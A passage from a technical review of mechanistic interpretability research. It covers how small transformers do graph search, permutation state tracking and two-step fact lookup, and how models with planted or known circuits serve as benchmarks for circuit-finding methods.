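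Similarity does not show that a model uses the extra paths, and in tests on other models, the continuous thoughts hardly mattered. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) describes them as placeholders because disturbing them had little effect on the answers. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues that in chess, the model's weights matter more than its continuous thoughts.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that both outcomes are possible, depending on how the model was trained. They removed all the continuous thoughts from models that answer questions about paths in a graph:

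| Model | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained on text and then fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, pretrained and fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer dominated from the first thought onward. In the two-layer models trained from scratch, the correct next node was strongest at the intermediate steps, but its wrong neighbours kept a substantial share.

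Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models learned a shortcut, because they get the answer in a single pass and then copy it along. "Shortcut" may be too dismissive, since GPT-2 has 12 layers and a model that merges paths could search a graph five links deep in fewer. The researchers did not investigate what happens inside that pass, so the models could be using a rule of thumb or doing a complete search. Depth alone does not explain why the fine-tuned models did not depend on their thoughts, since the 12-layer model trained from scratch did.

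The width of the vectors also matters. When the researchers made models deeper but narrower, with roughly the same number of parameters, accuracy fell from 96.0% with two layers to 72.4% with twelve. The narrow 12-layer models scored almost as well without their thoughts (70.0%). A vector that must hold many nodes needs enough dimensions to keep them distinct, much as an inventory does in counting.

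The large drops in the table are good evidence that models trained from scratch need their thoughts, but the exact figures are less reliable. In the comparison of widths, the two-layer design averaged 30.9% without thoughts over three seeds, more than double the 13.8% in the table. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. Removing the thoughts probably also put the models in a situation that never occurred in training, which is also a problem with setting an activation to zero.

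The drop also doesn't prove that the models search several paths in parallel. A model that follows only one path would also give some weight to the next node's neighbours if its prediction of that node were uncertain. To tell these apart, a researcher could remove a single frontier node from a thought by subtracting its vector. If the model searches in parallel, it should then fail when the goal lies beyond that node but still succeed when the goal lies beyond another.

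## Following a state through many updates

State tracking differs from path finding, where the graph stays the same during the search, because each update changes the state that the next update acts on. An ordinary program would store the current state and revise it once per update. A transformer with a dozen layers cannot do that for 100 updates in a single pass, but it can reread the whole input, which allows methods that take fewer sequential steps.

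### Three objects, four updates

In the permutation task, each update is a *permutation*, or rearrangement, of a fixed set of objects, and the model reports the new order each time. Three objects have 6 possible orders, and five have 120. Starting from ABC, four updates might go like this:

| Update | Order afterwards | Swaps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Swap the first two | BAC | 1 (odd) |
| 2. Swap the last two | BCA | 2 (even) |
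| 3. Move the first object to the end | CAB | 4 (even) |
| 4. Swap the first two | ACB | 5 (odd) |

(The third update counts as two swaps.)

The same answer also comes from combining neighbouring updates in a tree, before applying anything to ABC:

- Updates 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end.
- Updates 3 and 4 together swap the first and last objects.
- Those two results together swap the last two objects, which turns ABC into ACB.

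The tree takes two rounds instead of four steps. For 100 updates it takes seven rounds, because seven rounds can combine up to 2⁷ = 128 updates. Most of its intermediate results are rearrangements, and it finds the order after update 4 without using the order after update 3. A probe that looked for CAB as an intermediate result could therefore find nothing in a model that tracks the objects perfectly.

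### Fewer layers than updates

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied a more general problem. A *finite automaton* has a fixed number of states and a rule that determines the next one:

new state = rule(old state, input symbol).

Examples include the permutation task and a robot that moves left or right along a corridor and stays put when it hits a wall. Liu and colleagues call a network a *shortcut* if its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of updates. A shortcut can be correct on every input, unlike the counting rule that many bracket classifiers learn.

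Combining the updates in a tree has been proved to always work. Each symbol defines a table from old states to new ones, and merging two neighbouring tables gives another table of the same size. The number of layers therefore only needs to grow with the logarithm of the input length.

A fixed number of transformer layers can simulate many automata on inputs of any length. By a classic theorem, these automata can be split into counters that wrap around, such as one that tracks odd and even, and memory cells that hold the last value written. One layer can implement a counter by averaging, or a memory cell by attending to the latest write. The three-object task splits this way. The five-object task does not, and a fixed-depth solution to it would mean that the problem classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, contrary to a long-standing conjecture.

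Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 updates. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton with finitely many states, although training was unstable. In a model trained on the corridor task, some heads attended to the robot's latest contact with each wall, as a two-layer construction predicts. For most of the models, the only evidence about how they work is that they are accurate with few layers. They therefore can't be computing one update per layer, but they could be using many other algorithms, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to know which ones the models learned.

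A parity model trained on strings with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, on average, became less accurate as the share of 1s moved away from half, and did badly on counts that were rare in training. We would expect this if attention counts the 1s and the MLP learns separately whether each count is odd. Only about one in 60,000 random 100-bit strings has more than 70 ones, so the MLP would get almost no training on a count of 71.

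The transformers also failed on longer sequences, and varying the position numbers during training only partly helped. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed perfect in both tests, as did a transformer that wrote out each state and attended mainly to recent tokens.

### Two algorithms for permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas used probes and patching to find out which algorithm transformers learn for the permutation task. They mostly fine-tuned Pythia-160M on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. They first worked out what probes should find under four candidate algorithms:

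| Algorithm | Current order readable | Parity readable |
|---|---|---|
| One update per layer | At a steadily growing number of positions | No earlier than the order, if it depends on the order |
| A fixed number of layers | Everywhere after a few layers | Everywhere after a few layers |
| Tree | At about twice as many positions after each layer | No earlier than the order |
| Parity first, then a tree | At about twice as many positions after each layer | Everywhere after a few layers |

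Each trained model matched one of the last two rows. In the parity-first models for three objects, a probe on an early layer gave the correct order a probability of about one third. This is consistent with the model having computed only the parity by that layer, since an odd total in the example above leaves three possible orders, BAC, ACB and CBA.

For the patching test, Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored the original activations in one layer, from the first position up to a chosen point, and checked whether the original answer came back. In an idealised tree, the vector at the eighth position carries the effect of the first permutation after the layer that forms groups of eight, so restoring only the first four positions should not bring the answer back. In the trained models, the number of positions they had to restore grew roughly exponentially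 with depth.

In parity-first models, patching also found a middle region where restoring activations recovered part of the answer but with the wrong parity. This happened only when the original and changed sequences led to orders of different parity. These models had early heads that attended mainly to odd permutations. With three objects, one of these heads favoured odd permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the tree model did so at more than 3%.

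Probing and patching always matched a model to the same algorithm, so the evidence for this account does not come from probes alone. However, Li, Guo and Andreas describe the expected patterns as "necessary, but not sufficient" for an algorithm. Patching a whole stretch of positions shows how far information has travelled, but not what each vector represents. If a vector represents "move the first object to the end", inserting it into another sequence should change the answer in exactly that way. The second half of the parity-first algorithm is particularly uncertain, because different runs seem to represent the remaining information differently.

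### Which algorithm a model learns

Architecture and starting weights had more influence than model size on which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models usually learned the tree algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-first algorithm if they had not. Changing only the order of the training data sometimes changed which algorithm a model learned.

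Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Models trained to predict parity before the main task learned the parity-first algorithm, even when they were pretrained Pythia models. Untrained models learned the tree algorithm if they were first trained on artificial documents in which some permutations tended to occur together. Documents made of random permutations had no such effect. In all these comparisons, the researchers classified models early in training by how their accuracy fell on longer sequences, and did not probe or patch each model. The proportions of models using each algorithm are therefore inferred from behaviour.

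Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to a certain sequence length and then failed abruptly. Tree models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. They began to get the parity and the exact order wrong at the same length, whereas parity-first models still got the parity right at some lengths where they got the order wrong. In one experiment with gradually lengthening sequences, tree models trained on 25 permutations could already handle 50, but parity-first models could not.

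### Models that track only part of the state

Some transformers never get beyond the parity. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers from scratch, most of them with four layers. The models gave exact answers for the first few updates, after which their accuracy settled at

1 / (number of orders the model could not tell apart).

With three objects, knowing the parity leaves three possible orders, and accuracy was 33.3%. With four objects it leaves 12, and accuracy was about 8.3%. Shuffling the earlier updates hardly changed the predictions, as expected, because parity does not depend on their order. One four-object model was reliable for only the first nine updates, even after five million training steps.

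Depth may partly explain the contrast with Li, Guo and Andreas. A four-layer model that combines updates in pairs can cover at most 16 updates, while Pythia-160M's 12 layers are more than enough for 100. Models can also stop at a grouping other than parity. One of Zhang and Li's four-object models sorted the 24 possible arrangements into six groups of four, which requires some information about the order of the updates.

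The partial information a model keeps is a hint about its algorithm. An algorithm that combines updates in a tree must be able to combine a summary of one stretch of updates with a summary of the next. Parity meets this requirement, because two odd permutations combine into an even one, but the position of a single object does not. Suppose one stretch moves object A from first place to second, and all we know about the next stretch is where it moves the object in first place. We then cannot tell where A ends up. A network that processes one update at a time can track A alone, by looking up where each permutation sends the object in A's current place.

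In Zhang and Li's survey, standard transformers kept only information that can be combined in a tree, while recurrent networks also went through stages where they kept information that can't. The evidence for the transformers is indirect and comes from their outputs, supplemented by probes. In recurrent networks tracking five objects, Zhang and Li swapped the stored state's components along a few directions between sequences. At least 90% of the predictions over the next 50 updates then followed the partial state from the other sequence.

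State tracking also remains difficult for much larger models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) divides the problem into four levels. None of the pretrained models it evaluates, including closed frontier models, robustly solves the third level, where a variable's new value can depend on its old one. The three-object task belongs to this level and the five-object task to the fourth.

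### Chaining two remembered facts

In a chained lookup, each step uses the result of the previous one to find the next fact. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this with facts the model has to store in its weights. A model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 must give the birth year of Barack's wife without first writing her name. Michelle is the *bridge* between the two facts.

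The eight-layer model learned 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities. Its training data included all the single facts, but the two-step questions used only 95% of them. After 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of the training questions right but had never got more than 9.2% of new two-step questions right. After about 50 times as many steps, it was nearly perfect on new questions built from the same 95% of facts. It failed completely on questions built from the remaining facts, even after two million steps.

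Wang and colleagues located the mechanism with patching and the *logit lens*, which converts an intermediate vector into output scores as if it came from the last layer. The mechanism has three parts:

1. By layer 5, the model has looked up the first fact and stored the bridge, Michelle, at the position of the first relation ("wife").
2. It keeps the second relation ("born in") at that relation's own position.
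3. The remaining layers combine the two and look up the birth year.

The bridge was readable even when the model had only just memorised its training data, but replacing the vector that held it had little effect on the answer. The effect grew considerably as the model learned to generalise, so the late improvement seems to come from learning the second lookup.

This suggests an explanation for the failure on held-out facts. The early and late layers have separate weights, so the model needs a second copy of any fact it uses in the second step. Training doesn't reward storing that copy for facts that never appear in the second step. Sharing weights between layers improved performance on held-out facts, which supports this explanation. So did switching to a task where the model compares two people's ages, because it can look up both ages in the same early layers.

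Storage requirements may also explain why the two-step mechanism eventually prevails over memorisation. With nine two-step training questions for each of the 38,000 facts, memorising everything means storing 380,000 answers, including the facts themselves. The two-step mechanism needs only two copies of each fact, or 76,000 in total. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and stronger weight decay did speed up generalisation.

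### What later studies support and dispute

*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter form of patching to test what a vector represents. Suppose we take the vector for Michelle from the question about Barack's wife and insert it into a question about where someone's boss lives. If the vector represents the bridge, the answer should change to where Michelle lives. The swap worked mainly in the middle layers at the position of the first relation, which supports the first part of the mechanism.

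The same swaps almost never worked while the model was still memorising, even though the logit lens already revealed the bridge 92% of the time. Someone relying on the logit lens alone would have concluded far too early that the model was reasoning in two steps.

Ye and colleagues' models eventually handled held-out facts in the first step, but never in the second. Wang and colleagues used held-out facts in both steps, so the two results are consistent, and the missing second copy would explain both.

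In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report results that raise problems for the standard story. They studied models that share weights between layers. With certain extra training questions, accuracy showed the usual delayed jump, but the researchers found no bridge in the middle layers when they used the logit lens. They call this "fake grokking". The evidence for the missing bridge comes from the lens alone, and the models might store the bridge in a form that the lens cannot read. Ye and colleagues found that their models abandoned a readable form even when training encouraged it. But the fake-grokked models also failed to combine new facts with old ones, which is separate evidence that they work differently.

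The other problem is that models that did form the expected mechanism could use a newly learned fact in the first step almost immediately, but not in the second. Since the layers share weights, the lack of a second copy of the fact does not obviously explain this failure.

The order of the steps is also in dispute. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) cites later work in which the answer could be read from earlier layers than the bridge could. A strict two-stage account does not predict this result, but readability alone cannot show which information the model uses first.

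### Following the hops through a looped network

Tasks with longer chains let researchers check many intermediate results. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, gave models the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and asked which node comes a given number of links after the start. They compared two networks of the same effective depth, one that ran a block of four layers eight times and one with 32 separate layers.

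In the looped network, a probe could read each successive node on the path a few layers after the previous one. In the ordinary network, on a path of four links, the probe could read no node beyond the start in the first 25 layers. The three intermediate nodes and the answer all became readable between layers 26 and 30.

Sesodia and colleagues replaced intermediate states in the looped network with states from a prompt that had the same cycle but a different start, and concluded that the network uses the nodes the probe had found. The probes had a control with shuffled labels, but they read only the position just before the answer. The ordinary network could therefore have built parts of the path at other positions, as in path merging, and collected them near the end. This makes the late burst weak evidence that the ordinary network did no useful work in the first 25 layers.

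The learning rate also affected the comparison. At the rate first chosen, the looped network solved the task with all five random seeds and the ordinary one with none. At a lower rate, the ordinary network succeeded with four of the five.

### Do written steps reveal the mechanism?

As with parity, a model that writes out the state after every update has less to compute in each pass. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of such models and found sets of late MLP neurons that identify each state with nearly 100% accuracy. They interpret this as an automaton inside the model, but an automaton also needs the right transitions between states, which this accuracy does not establish. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a higher standard for such claims, requiring that the proposed states predict transitions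 on new data and that changing a state have the expected effect on the output. The paper also compares the results with an untrained transformer.

Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, taught models with about a million parameters to write intermediate steps. Their models read a balanced string of brackets as a tree, in which the pairs directly inside another pair are its children. One task is to output the opening brackets on the path to the deepest node. The written steps remove the shallowest leaf each time until only that path is left:

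```
input    (()[{}()])
step 1   ([{}()])
step 2   ([()])
answer   ([(
```

Valle and Reid tested the models on tree depths that they had left out of training. In a control, they replaced the written steps in the training data with dots:

| Depths left out | No steps | Written steps | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 80.5% | 98.0% | 4.3% |
| Highest | 50.9% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| Lowest | 39.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% |

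Written steps helped most when the depths missing from training lay between depths the model had seen. They hurt performance on the shallowest trees, which need more steps than any tree in training. The results with dots show that extra tokens alone do not produce the benefit. But dots are not a neutral control, because models trained with them did far worse than models with no steps at all.

The written steps reveal only part of the mechanism. The last step contains the answer, so the model may copy the opening brackets from it. But the steps do not show how the network finds the shallowest leaf, which it has to do within a single pass, and Valle and Reid did not analyse the models' internals. Their training data also left out 15% of the steps at random, so the models learned to do some of the pruning without writing it down.

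Editing a step would test whether the model relies on the steps it writes. In the example, someone could change step 2 from `([()])` to `([{}])`. A model that copies from the last step should then answer `([{`, while one that works from the original string should still answer `([(`.

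## Turning a solved task into a benchmark

A benchmark tests interpretability methods, whereas editing a written step tests one account of one model. Researchers start with a model whose mechanism they already know and check whether a method can find it. They score the method against their description of the mechanism, so any error in the description counts against methods that get the model right.

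### What an answer key needs

Even a convincing paper about a model leaves out much of what a benchmark requires:

| Requirement | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| Released weights | Other researchers retrain the model and get a different mechanism |
| A stated level of detail | One method names attention heads, another names neurons, and nobody can compare them |
| Several seeds | A method does well on one network by luck |
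| Inputs on which rival mechanisms disagree | A wrong account passes every test |
| An untrained control | A method gets credit for structure that was there before training |
| A scoring rule fixed in advance | Researchers choose the baseline or ablation that suits their method |
| A rule for different but valid descriptions | A correct answer in another form counts as wrong |

Each trained network needs its own answer key, because networks can solve the same task in different ways. If a key for bracket matching required the second layer to attend to the top of the stack, most of the models that Wen and colleagues trained would not match it, even though they close brackets almost perfectly.

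### A benchmark for balanced brackets

Suppose we want to compare *circuit-finding methods*, which score every connection between a model's components by its importance for some behaviour. We first need strings that separate the counting rule from the nesting rule:

| String | Equal counts | Depth never below zero | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | yes | yes | accept | accept |
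| `())(()` | yes | no | accept | reject |
| `((()()` | no | yes | reject | reject |
| `)))()(` | no | no | reject | reject |

The rules give different answers only on the second kind of string. Li and colleagues left these strings out of training and got models of both types, so a benchmark for the nesting rule should include them in training. The third kind helps locate the count check inside the network.

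Next we need a model with a known mechanism. We could write the two-layer scheme from the first section in RASP and compile it with *Tracr*. But most of the weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 models with known circuits. A method tuned on such a network might fail on an ordinary one. They therefore train a new network to reproduce the compiled model's internal steps:

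1. Assign each part of the program to an attention head or MLP in the new network.
2. Run the program and the network on `(()())`, but give the nesting check the value it has on `())(()`. The program now answers "unbalanced", and training pushes the network to do the same.
3. Swap the output of a component that has no assigned role. Training penalises any change in the answer.

When Gupta and colleagues left out the third step, components without a role still affected the answer.

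In an idealised version of our bracket network, the key has eight connections:

```
input → averaging head
averaging head → first MLP → flag head → second MLP
averaging head → copying head → second MLP
input → copying head
second MLP → answer
```

We count the input as a single part that supplies both tokens and positions. With two layers, four heads per layer and at most one connection between any two parts, there are 54 possible connections, of which 46 are outside the circuit. We would train several copies from different seeds, each with the roles assigned to different heads.

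Circuit-finding methods usually patch activations between pairs of inputs. If we pair `(()())` with `((()()`, the depth never drops below zero in either, so patching the three connections that carry the flags has no effect on the answer. If we pair it with `())(()`, patching those connections does affect the answer, but both strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so patching the count check does not. The key therefore needs a fixed set of pairs that tests both the flags and the count check. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that includes language models, also fixes its pairs in advance, because the choice of the second input largely defines the task.

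Gupta and colleagues score methods by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the control, we would run the method on an untrained network with the same layout and score its results against the same circuit. A result well above 0.5 would mean the method can identify part of the circuit from the layout alone.

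We should also test whether the circuit works when we ablate everything else. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier evidence that measuring the overlap between two circuits is a poor substitute for this test. It also warns against keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component, because the circuit can then use connections that the method never identified. *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines thirteen circuit-finding algorithms with six diagnostics and matched baselines, so researchers don't have to write all the software themselves.

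### How an incomplete key penalises a correct method

A key for an ordinary trained model can easily miss something. Redwood Research's bracket checker, for example, probably has a second way to detect nesting failures that the published account omits. Suppose a model with 54 possible connections uses the eight listed above and four more that form a second route. The key lists only the first eight. A method that finds all twelve gets this result:

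| | In the key | Not in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the method | 8 | 4 |
| Not reported | 0 | 42 |

Its precision, the share of reported connections that are in the key, is 8/12, or 67%, while a method that misses the second route entirely gets 100%.

AUROC has the same problem. If the correct method gives its highest scores to the four omitted connections, its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.91. That drop is large compared with the differences researchers try to measure. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network to recognise circuits and got a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 planted models left out of its training, 0.02 higher than the 0.926 from a version that could not pass information between connections.

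One remedy is to mark untested connections as "unknown" and leave them out of the score. Both methods would then tie, which is fairer but gives no credit for finding the second route. Testing the disputed connections would be better. We could hold the first route at its values for `(()())` and give the second route its values for `())(()`. If the answer changes to "unbalanced", the four connections belong in the key.

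A method may also describe the right computation in different units, such as one direction spread over two heads. Scoring that description by its overlap with a list of heads would be unfair. A reasonable rule is to accept any description at the stated level of detail that predicts the results of new swaps as well as the key does. The rule must also limit how flexible the description can be, since Sutter and colleagues showed that an unrestricted mapping can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

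### Planted, published and unsolved models

Researchers who don't want to build their own benchmark can choose from three kinds of existing model:

| Kind of model | Example | Source of the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled or planted | *Tracr*, *InterpBench* | Researchers put the mechanism there | May not resemble learned mechanisms |
| Trained, with a published circuit | OpenAI's weight-sparse models | Researchers analysed the model | The account may be incomplete or wrong |
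| Trained, with no answer supplied | AlgZoo | None; the score uses the model's accuracy | A good score need not come with a readable explanation |

Planted mechanisms are the most certain, but some doubt remains. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components in their networks with average values, only those in the circuit mattered. When they used zeros instead, other components mattered too. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore not be "entirely true", although replacing components with zeros is an unreliable form of ablation. Planting also often fails. When Tan and colleagues tried it with 30 more programs, only 8 of the resulting models passed their check.

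Each *InterpBench* model also performs only one small task, whereas components of a language model take part in many. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) address this by training several circuits into one transformer so that they share MLPs.

The weight-sparse models learned their mechanisms from Python code, and Gao and colleagues have released both the weights and the pruned circuits. The circuit that closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it is probably a better answer key than the bracket-depth circuit, because Gao and colleagues are more confident about it. One MLP neuron detects quotation marks and another records their type, then an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit uses 9 of these components' 41 connections to the rest of the network, while the simplified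 bracket circuit uses 4 of 283. Fewer unexplained connections mean fewer places for a hidden second route. Researchers should still run causal scrubbing on the circuit before using it, because of the doubts that the February 2026 replication raised.

AlgZoo avoids the problem of an incomplete answer key because ARC scores estimates of a model's accuracy instead of descriptions of its mechanism. Any valid analysis can succeed, whatever units it uses. For its 432-parameter challenge, ARC also supplies five more models with the same architecture but different seeds. The benchmark tests whether a method can exploit a network's structure, but not whether a circuit-finding method has selected the right heads.

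### The Sparse Transformer

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) introduces a testbed that applies the idea of known parts to ordinary English. It uses five-layer language models trained on short children's stories. In the main model, each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active at each token. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, one per active neuron, which serve as the answer key.

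Such a key is useful only if the neurons are meaningful units. To check, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in new passages. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The figure was 66.7% for an ordinary model with equally wide MLPs, so the gain comes mainly from limiting the number of active neurons.

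They also looked for small circuits behind 16 predictions. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce at least 95% of the model's probability for the next word, and only one prediction needed more than 50. But these circuits can be incomplete. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons reproduced 96% of the probability of "mirror", yet removing them from the model left 90% of the original probability. Other neurons must support the same word, so if the answer key listed only those three, a method would lose points for finding the rest.

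The main experiment compares two ways of finding features. A sparse autoencoder receives the MLP's output and rebuilds it from a few learned features. A *transcoder* receives the MLP's input and predicts the output, also using a few learned features. Korznikov and colleagues gave each as many features as the MLP has neurons, then compared each neuron's output vector with the most similar learned vector. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder, where 1 means the same direction.

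The autoencoder's failure is striking because every output is a sum of a few fixed vectors, exactly as the autoencoder assumes. The transcoder also outperformed it with other sparsity settings and training seeds. However, all the transcoders have the same general form as the MLP they imitate, with one wide layer and few active neurons, so their advantage could be smaller on an ordinary dense MLP.

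Korznikov and colleagues made a dense MLP for this kind of comparison by training 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse ones. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated roles. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. A harder benchmark could test whether a method can recover the original sparse neurons from the dense copy, although the copy may not use the same units to compute its answers.

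The release includes 35 models with different widths and sparsity levels, with snapshots from every tenth of training. All the models use the same random seed, so researchers can't use them to measure how much results vary between seeds. The known vectors cover only the MLPs, and there is no comparable answer key for attention, which performs much of the computation in the bracket-matching and graph-search algorithms.

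### Does success transfer to language models?

The most direct evidence comes from Mueller and colleagues, who ran the same methods on a planted model and on language models. The planted model and the language models in the table below all performed the two-name sentence task that Sutter and colleagues also used. The planted model's score is AUROC. The language models have no known correct circuit, so their score measures how much the circuit's behaviour differs from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes.

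| Method | Planted model (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimate the effect from gradients, replacing activations with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| The same, replacing them with values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, with gradients taken at several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
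| Estimate the effect of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The multi-step gradient method did best on the planted model and was among the best on both language models, as we would hope. But patching each connection separately did worse than random scores on the planted model and best of all on GPT-2. Across the ten methods that Mueller and colleagues ran on these models, the rank correlation between a method's score on the planted model and its score on the language model is about 0.65 for Qwen and roughly zero for GPT-2.

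These figures don't settle the question, because different types of model were scored in different ways. A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without matching its true connections. Mueller and colleagues also used only one planted model, and they used fewer examples for the slow patching method, which may have worsened its results.

Planted models do not always favour the same methods. On 16 *InterpBench* models, a method that removes connections one after another and measures the effect clearly beat the simple gradient method. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to match the program perfectly. The gradient method may have done badly because of how they planted the circuits. A method that learns from planted examples, like the one from Tan and colleagues, could instead do well by recognising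 traces of the planting. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to planted models.

There is some evidence that planted models are realistic enough to be useful. Gupta and colleagues applied one circuit-finding method to planted, compiled and ordinarily trained networks, then removed the parts that the method rejected. Accuracy after removal in the planted networks tracked accuracy in the ordinary networks more closely than accuracy in the compiled networks did. But the ordinary networks were just as small and performed the same simple tasks, so this is only weak evidence about large language models.

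To connect small circuits to dense models more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and mapped the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, which involved the end of a line of code. The two models evidently share some information about quotation marks. But Gao and colleagues had trained the sparse model to match the dense one, so the experiment does not show that separately trained sparse and dense models use the same circuits.

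*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that several entries improved on earlier methods for finding circuits in language models, for example by averaging the scores of different methods. It lists no results for these entries on models with planted circuits, so the competition doesn't show whether the same changes help to find known circuits.

Failure on a small model may be more informative than success. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find a circuit in their simple networks will not give faithful results in the largest language models. The patching result on GPT-2 counts against this argument, but it shows only that the circuit behaves like the model, not that the circuit is correct. A failure is more convincing when researchers can explain it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*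 uses a small Boolean model to show that cross-layer transcoders, a popular tool, can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same output. Their training objective encourages this, so researchers have good reason to look for the same error in language models.

ARC makes a related argument for AlgZoo. Language models can easily perform its tasks, so understanding AlgZoo's tiny networks is necessary, though not sufficient, for fully understanding a language model.

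Researchers could remove the largest uncertainty in the comparison by Mueller and colleagues with a fairly small experiment. A planted model has both a key and observable behaviour, so they could calculate both scores on it. If patching each connection scored well on behaviour but badly against the key, the scoring rule probably caused the reversal on GPT-2. If it scored badly on both, the planted model would be the more likely cause.
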